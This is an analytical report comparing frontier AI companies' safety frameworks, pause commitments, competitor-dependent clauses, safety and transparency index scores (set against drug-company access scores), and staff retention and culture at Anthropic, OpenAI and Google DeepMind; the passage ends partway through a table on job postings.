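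At each company, insiders make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in 2026, but the section is thin and the company still relies on internal judgement, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

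Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review. It must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, can also demand a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They publish their findings but cannot block a release, and Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment.

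### Biological weapons in all three frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same first threshold for biological weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. At these thresholds, both companies require protection against misuse and against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied these safeguards to a released model in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, both as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

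The second threshold concerns new weapons rather than known ones. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. There are a few hundred such specialists in the world. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

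OpenAI and Anthropic again describe much the same dangers, but here their responses differ. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic commits to extending its existing level of protection to more uses of the model, and to advising policymakers on detection and response. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to do this alone. OpenAI's written commitment is therefore stricter, although Anthropic is better known for caution.

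Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had only one critical level for these weapons. A model reached it if, in reference scenarios, it gave people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is close to its rivals' first threshold but stresses expected harm more than the user's education. A model could plausibly cross one company's threshold and not another's, so two labs may not mean the same thing when they report that a model is below the threshold.

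### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of the twelve frameworks. They scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, was 54%.

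| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling, which is the score a company would get by matching the best company on every criterion, is the most useful number in the study for judging how alike the companies are. Suppose two companies are scored on two criteria. If both meet only the first, each scores 50% and the ceiling is 50%. If one meets only the first and the other only the second, each still scores 50%, but the ceiling is 100%. A ceiling well above the best company's score therefore means that different companies are good at different things. In this study the ceiling is 20 points above Anthropic's score, the highest of the twelve, and the whole gap comes from criteria on which another company beats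 Anthropic.

Scoring errors probably explain some of the gap. The ceiling takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so it also includes the scorers' most generous errors. If all twelve frameworks truly deserved 30% on every criterion, and the scores contained independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the ceiling would be about 38% even though no framework was better than any other. Errors would have to be much larger to produce the whole 20-point gap.

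The companies differ clearly in their governance scores for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. The other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Cohere, which came last overall, outscored two of the three leading labs on this measure. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

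The companies' frameworks are most alike in what they leave out. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They typically described research directions rather than actual safeguards for preventing a loss of control over AI. These shared gaps matter more for safety than the shared headings, because if every company tests for the same few known dangers, all of them could miss a new kind.

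Stelling and colleagues list three limits of their method. The most important is that documented commitments may not match what a company does. The other two are that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

Companies don't always do everything their frameworks require. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. A company can also do more than its framework requires, as Anthropic did when it held back its hacking model.

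SaferAI took its criteria from nuclear power and aviation but scored no reactor operators or airlines. Anthropic's score is about four times Cohere's, but nobody knows whether the scores of twelve airlines, measured in the same way, would be closer together. The twelve AI companies also differ greatly in size, and the scores of the three leading labs alone would probably cover a narrower range. The scores are also out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared.

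### How the promises to pause changed

A pause commitment is a lab's promise to stop training or releasing models if stated safety conditions are not met. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

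Anthropic had loosened some of the surrounding rules by then. In 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Two months later it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk. Anthropic explained each change, and some of its explanations are reasonable. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and warned that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat.

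The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its safety framework. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It also argues that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research on leading models. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

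Critics answer that a promise to pause is worth having only if it holds when rivals are ahead. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments can be trusted. The timing partly supports the critics. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, since it required a written case about misalignment and safeguards that Anthropic largely had already. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which one lab pauses and the others race ahead, has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the promise was tested.

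Anthropic's revisions since February have been mixed. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside review. In July it limited access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them.

Reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index, a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, which they called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and its reviewers largely share that concern, but the companies' own documents show the changes. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote in February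 2025 only that it "might" pause development if its safeguards were not ready.

OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level, and in August 2026 had to decide how to apply it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted a weakness in the promise, which was that OpenAI did not specify how it would respond to Critical abilities beyond halting until it had worked out the safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

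In between, OpenAI paused only some of its work. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Meanwhile, some training and testing of Astra continued under new security rules. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether those rules count as the safeguards OpenAI had promised to specify first. The company had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, yet on 18 August it was still describing the update as future work. Even so, the delays were expensive by OpenAI's own account, which makes them better evidence of its priorities than the wording of the promise. The labs may also be converging on a new kind of document. OpenAI's *Towards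 safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any large training run of this kind, a method close to Google DeepMind's safety cases and to the "strong arguments" for safety that Anthropic recommends.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Before 2026, each of the three leading labs had written that its own standard might depend on its rivals'. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2025 policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

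OpenAI's version allows it to reduce its safeguard requirements for a kind of risk if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 3, OpenAI could in principle drop to just above 3.

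The reasoning behind this clause is stronger for some dangers than for others. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents less harm. But a second model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger, however careless the first developer was.

Anthropic's current clauses concern delay and apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI.

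| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Several are close, and at least one cannot make the argument or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

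The last situation seems the most likely. When the leading labs' models are similar in ability, no lab is likely to have clear evidence that it is far ahead, so the first case probably won't apply. The second case requires every serious competitor to be careful, so one careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise. The promise is similar to a conditional pause, which a lab would join only if named rivals also stopped, but it depends on whether rivals are safe, not whether they stop. The calls for a joint slowdown later in 2026 start from the same problem.

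The clauses can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks other companies already create, its board and the Trust must both approve. These are real restraints, but the pressure to raise standards is weaker than the pressure to lower them, because Anthropic owes only an effort when a rival improves but can be released from a promise to delay when a rival is careless. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

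Each company also needs to know a good deal about its rivals to apply these clauses properly. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and will have to rely on its best judgement. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, give competitors some of that information about Anthropic. Until competitors publish something comparable, Anthropic's promise to delay will seldom apply.

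## Safety scores of nine AI companies set beside those of twenty drug companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on one scale, which makes a rough comparison with another sector possible. It covers both the intentions set out in companies' safety frameworks and what the companies have done, including the tests they have run, the harms critics attribute to their products and their treatment of staff who raise concerns.

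The Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0 and F is 0. It averaged the numbers across reviewers and then across domains.

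| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
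| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

*"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.*

The three leading labs' grades are closest in risk assessment, where all three got a C+. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest set of risks, and another praised Anthropic's tests for misalignment. None of the three labs had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm. Their grades are nearly as close in existential safety, because the panel found no explicit safety strategy at any of them.

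Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ most in governance, where Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores are 1.3 points apart. This domain covers whistleblower protection and legal structure, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual legal structures. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers thought OpenAI had not lived up to its policy. The three labs differ less in what they disclose. Anthropic publishes both the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and a description of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only the description, and Google DeepMind publishes neither.

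### What moved Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth of eight companies, with a score of 1.17, and Meta sixth, with 1.10. By the summer Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had dropped to seventh.

Meta's grade improved in four domains. Reviewers credited the company with more testing and a framework that explained in more detail how its models could cause harm. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. xAI's grade fell in four domains, with the largest drops in information sharing (C to D) and governance (D to F). Reviewers found no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure tying release decisions to crossed thresholds.

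Some of this change may come from which companies answered the institute's survey. Of the two, only xAI answered in the winter and only Meta in the summer. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers also give reviewers evidence for other domains.

Small changes in letter grades mean even less. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C between the two editions because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

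### Twenty drug companies and access to medicine

The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Access to Medicine Index 2024* (2024) is a similar assessment of drug companies. The foundation is a Dutch nonprofit whose funders include the British and Dutch governments, the Gates Foundation and two investment managers. Every two years it scores 20 large research-based companies, which together take in more than half of the world's pharmaceutical revenue. The scores run from 0 to 5 and measure how much each company does to get its products to people in 113 low- and middle-income countries. The 2024 edition used 32 indicators in three areas: governance, research and development, and product delivery.

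A new edition came out on 10 November 2026. It covers the same companies with 29 indicators, so the two sets of scores are similar but not strictly comparable. The foundation publishes the latest scores in its *Index ranking*.

| Company | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novartis | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| GSK | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| Sanofi | 3.52 | 3.17 |
| Pfizer | 3.50 | 2.96 |
| AstraZeneca | 3.43 | 3.28 |
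| Johnson & Johnson | 3.43 | 2.26 |
| Merck KGaA | 3.27 | 2.81 |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Takeda | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Bayer | 3.13 | 3.15 |
| Roche | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Novo Nordisk | 2.88 | 2.67 |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | 2.63 | 2.34 |
| Eisai | 2.62 | 2.25 |
| Astellas | 2.23 | 1.67 |
| Gilead | 2.21 | 2.03 |
| Merck & Co. | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Daiichi Sankyo | 1.94 | 1.65 |
| Eli Lilly | 1.84 | 1.66 |
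| AbbVie | 1.61 | 1.29 |

### Working out the spread

For the three leading labs, the coefficient of variation works out as follows:

1. The mean of 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 is 2.32.
2. The scores differ from the mean by 0.34, -0.04 and -0.31. The squares of these differences add up to 0.213.
3. Dividing by 2, one fewer than the number of companies, gives 0.107. The square root of that, 0.33, is the sample standard deviation.
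4. Dividing 0.33 by 2.32 gives a coefficient of 0.14.

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine AI companies, summer 2026 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Three leading labs, summer 2026 | 2.32 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 20 drug companies, 2024 | 2.87 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 20 drug companies, 2026 | 2.59 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
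| Three largest drug companies, 2024 | 2.90 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Three largest drug companies, 2026 | 2.50 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Three highest-scoring drug companies, 2024 | 3.67 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The safety scores of the nine AI companies vary between two and three times as much as those of the 20 drug companies, but the scores of the three leading labs vary less than the drug companies' scores. Taken at face value, this supports the view that the main divide is between the leading three and the other AI companies.

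The three leading labs are better compared with the three largest drug companies than with all 20. By total revenue in 2024, those three were Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Merck & Co. Their coefficient is about 0.22, 1.5 times the labs', but this depends heavily on which company ranks third. Pfizer's revenue was within about 1% of Merck's, and replacing Merck with Pfizer lowers the 2024 coefficient to 0.07, which makes the labs look like the more varied group.

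Comparing the three leading labs with the three highest-scoring drug companies would be a mistake, even though these labs also have the three highest safety scores. The labs count as leading because of their models' ability, whereas the drug companies would be chosen by the same scores we are comparing. The top three scores out of 20 will nearly always be close together, and here their coefficient is only 0.04. Using them would make the labs look almost four times as varied as drug companies, purely because of how we chose the drug companies.

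The 20 drug companies form 1,140 possible groups of three, and in about 300 of them the 2024 scores are at least as close together as the leading labs' scores. The leading labs are therefore somewhat more alike than a typical trio of large drug companies, but not unusually so.

### What could overturn the comparison

The two indices measure different things, which is the biggest problem with the comparison. Selling medicine affordably in poor countries is a social contribution that a drug company can neglect without endangering its main business, whereas avoiding catastrophe is supposed to be central to how an AI lab builds its product. An index of how drug companies test their medicines and report side effects would be a closer match. Its scores would probably vary less, since regulators enforce a minimum standard, but that is a guess.

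The zero points are also arbitrary. If every grade were worth one point more, so that an F counted as 1 instead of 0, the coefficient of variation for the nine AI companies would fall from 0.66 to 0.37. Dividing the standard deviation by the length of the scale is cruder but avoids some of this problem. The result is 20% for the nine AI companies and 13% for the drug companies in 2024, so the AI companies still vary more, but by a factor of 1.5 rather than nearly 3. For the three leading labs, it is about 8%.

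The floor at zero, by contrast, hides differences among the weakest companies. Six of the nine got an F for existential safety, and reviewers could not go lower even if one of the six was much worse than the others. The true spread in points could therefore be larger.

The choice of companies also affects the coefficient. The institute selects companies mainly by the ability of their models, but it also wants at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. Without DeepSeek and Mistral, Europe's only entrant, the coefficient is 0.52, still about twice the figure for drug companies.

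The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so the size of the error from reviewers' judgement is unknown. Suppose that five reviewers graded each domain and that their grades for a company varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, or about two steps on the letter scale. A company's overall score would then have a standard error of about 0.11, and the gap between two companies would have one of about 0.15. On these assumptions, noise could easily explain the gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta. For someone choosing a supplier, the index is probably more reliable for separating the leading three companies from the rest than for ranking those three.

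Disclosure is harder to dismiss. In both editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. The direct reward for answering is small: if reviewers weighted everything equally, one indicator out of ten in one domain out of six could move the overall score by at most 0.07. The indirect reward could be much larger, because the institute relies on what companies reveal and admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A careful but secretive company would do badly. (Causation could also run the other way, since a company with good practices has more reason to describe them.)

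The Future of Life Institute's campaigning may also bias the scores. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. An outside panel does the grading, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators. A bias that lowered every score by the same amount would not change the standard deviation but would raise the coefficient of variation. If the reviewers had given every company half a point more, the coefficient for the nine would be 0.48. Leaving out existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's cause, hardly changes the result. The coefficient is then about 0.62, counting each F as zero.

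The nine AI companies vary more than the 20 drug companies in every one of these numerical checks, though the size of the difference changes from check to check. The three leading labs no longer look unusually close to one another when Pfizer replaces Merck in the comparison.

### A second index, for transparency

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored most of the same AI companies with a different method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* checks 13 developers against 100 one-point indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users.

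| Company | Transparency score (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 |

The three leading labs again score highest of these eight, and their coefficient of variation is again 0.14. The coefficient for all eight is 0.36, compared with 0.67 in the safety index. But there is no longer a sharp divide, as OpenAI is only three points ahead of DeepSeek and the largest gap between adjacent scores is lower down, between Alibaba and Mistral.

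The scores of the other five developers make the leading labs look even less exceptional. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. These three are not frontier labs and sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation. Amazon scored 39 and the image company Midjourney 14.

Wan and colleagues point out that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, were in the exact middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. This is close to what DiMaggio and Powell would predict, since a company that wants to seem respectable only needs to match its peers.

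Of the 35 indicators OpenAI met, Anthropic met 33, missing only those on rewards for finding bugs and on deleting users' data. Anthropic also met about a dozen that OpenAI did not. If each company had met the same number of indicators at random, they would have had about 16 in common. Some indicators are easy for every company to meet, which raises the overlap between any two, but Wan and colleagues singled out this pair, along with Amazon and Google, as having highly correlated practices. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, all three leading labs are also among ten developers that disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact.

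Transparency scores also favour companies that put effort into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than the six, including Anthropic, for which the researchers gathered the information themselves. Scores can change quickly. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023, and last and second-last in 2025.

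### Why the other six score lower on safety

The gap in the safety index between the leading three companies and the other five scored in both editions widened from winter to summer. The leading three's average barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.32, but the other five's average fell from 1.08 to 0.84, despite Meta's improvement. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and some changes to the panel may account for part of the fall.

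Regulation in the companies' home countries may explain why Chinese companies' documents look different, but it does not explain the divide between the leading group and the other companies. Chinese law requires developers to register algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content, but no binding national rule explicitly addresses the extreme risks that weigh heavily in the index. The Future of Life Institute accepts that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects other things of them, and it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce the bias. But the three Chinese companies average 0.74, close to the 0.77 average of the three non-Chinese companies outside the leading group. xAI is subject to the same American laws as Anthropic and scores a quarter as high. Mistral is based in the European Union, which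 has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, and came last, although some compliance deadlines had not yet arrived.

Openness of weights fits the divide better, but it probably isn't the cause. All six lower-scoring companies have released the weights of at least some major models, which makes misuse harder to prevent. If that explained their scores, the gap should be widest in current harms, the domain that covers safeguards against misuse. But Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind in that domain, while in risk assessment both got an F and the leaders got a C+. A company that publishes weights can still test a model first and report the results. Companies that release weights also differ widely on the transparency index, where IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

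Distance from the frontier could matter, because companies with the most capable models meet new dangers first and have more reason to prepare for them, but the distance is short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the four highest-ranked models were closed and the next four open, and that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. A company four months behind will soon need the same tests. Some of the companies that are behind also can't blame a lack of money, since Meta and Alibaba are among the richest in the index.

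The remaining explanation is leaders' priorities and the working culture that forms around them. The index does not measure culture directly and, by its own account, may undervalue it, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and they described Mistral's leaders as playing down or dismissing extreme risks. They also noticed that Meta's attitude to those risks had changed after a leadership reshuffle. Wan and colleagues similarly think that transparency depends mainly on how much priority a company gives it. Nobody can separate these causes statistically, because there are only nine companies and the same three have private weights, frontier models and early safety frameworks. Meta's case is still informative, because its grades rose in four domains within about seven months while its home country stayed the same.

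## Staff and working culture at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Priorities and working culture may help explain why the three leading labs score higher on safety than Meta and xAI. Their shared history makes it harder to tell whether the three have one culture or several. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to DeepMind, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and researchers have moved among all three ever since.

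### Common origins

DeepMind's founders set it up in London in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if advanced AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two of them and nine others founded OpenAI that December.

Dario Amodei later ran research at OpenAI and oversaw GPT-3, the 2020 language model that ChatGPT grew out of. In 2021 Amodei and six colleagues started Anthropic. Former employees say in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mention personal conflict between Amodei and Altman. The rift led to a race towards ever more powerful models, according to Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common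 good?*

Other people from OpenAI have since founded companies. Musk started xAI in 2023, the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the former technology chief Mira Murati later started Thinking Machines Lab. These companies have struggled to keep their own founders. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta and that four of Thinking Machines' co-founders left within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly went back to OpenAI. The researcher Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta that August.

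The labs' methods also have common origins. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, and all three labs later used versions of the technique in their chatbots. The paper's authors included Amodei and Jan Leike, who has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn.

### Who stays and who leaves

The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles and uses the data to help the start-ups it funds recruit. It counted how many of each lab's recruits were still there after two years. According to *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* (Jackson, 2025), the Anthropic recruits in the count joined between 2021 and early 2023.

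*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies up to August 2026. Zeki also sells data on the industry, so neither source is academic, but Zeki isn't a venture investor.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
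| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Technical staff hired for each one who left (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 | 3 |
| Annual growth in technical staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | Not reported |
| Where people leaving Google DeepMind went (Zeki) | 25% | 14% | n/a | 21% |

*Hires per leaver are for 2025, except Google DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. The last row covers the 12 months before the analysis.*

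SignalFire's retention figures put Anthropic and DeepMind roughly level. *Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026) describes Anthropic in those years as having fewer than 200 people. If 200 recruits had each independently had an 80% chance of staying, chance alone would typically move the retention rate by about three points. OpenAI's 13-point deficit is too large for chance to explain. But the period measured included the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and it ended before rivals began making their largest pay offers in the summer of 2025.

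SignalFire also reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. These ratios seem to be based on the number of people who moved, so they depend partly on the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and everyone was equally likely to switch, three people would move to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. Size probably explains some of the imbalance, but not all.

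Zeki's ratio of hires to leavers has a similar problem, because fast growth raises it even if nobody becomes more loyal. Suppose two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year. If one grows by 20%, it must hire three people for every leaver, and if the other grows by 150%, it must hire 16. Since growth equals hires minus leavers, the leaving rate can be recovered:

leavers as a share of starting staff = growth rate / (hires per leaver − 1)

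This gives an annual departure rate of about 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. The estimate is rough, because the hiring ratios are for 2025 and the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022. On these figures, Anthropic loses people at about a third of OpenAI's rate, compared with a quarter using the raw ratios.

Staff retention has changed most at DeepMind. A columnist for Fortune (2026) remembers DeepMind boasting that nobody ever left, and in mid-2023 it was still hiring about 12 technical staff for every one who left, compared with about 2 now. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Current and former staff told Nolan that the causes included low morale, large cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. Such shares also give Anthropic's staff a financial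 reason to stay until they can sell them freely, so its retention after the listing should be a better guide to loyalty than its current figures.

### How movement makes labs both more and less alike

Parekh argues that labs converge when the same few hundred people rotate through all of them. This is probably true of know-how. An engineer who has seen how one lab fixed a training problem can use the fix at the next, and the old employer still has it, so even one move can make two labs more alike. Companies try to prevent this. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers to keep competitors from benefiting from its research, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

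Staff moves can make the labs' values less alike, because an employee who leaves over a disagreement takes that view away from the old employer. Suppose two labs have 100 staff each, and half the people at each lab care about safety above all. If 20 safety-minded people move from the first lab to the second, and 20 less worried people move the other way, the first lab has 30 safety-minded staff and the second has 70. The labs now differ much more in values, although 40 people have carried know-how between them.

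Some moves fit this pattern. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. But many people choose between labs for more ordinary reasons. Ivan Vendrov had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022 and was leaning towards OpenAI. He writes in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) that he made his decision after talking to an Anthropic co-founder who claimed to have the trust of serious people in Washington. Higher pay should weaken sorting by values further. A source told Axios that Amodei worries about new recruits coming for the money instead of the mission.

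Growth may matter more than movement between labs. Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152% in a year, so at least 60% of the people there at the end of the year had joined during it. The corresponding shares are 49% for OpenAI and 21% for Google DeepMind. If Anthropic keeps growing at that rate, it will have to teach its culture to a new majority every year, which would be hard for any organisation.

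### What the labs are hiring for

Job advertisements give some idea of who will join the labs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the labs' open roles in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. "Go-to-market" roles are sales and related jobs, including technical staff who help customers start using AI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, early 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, early 2025 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
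| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
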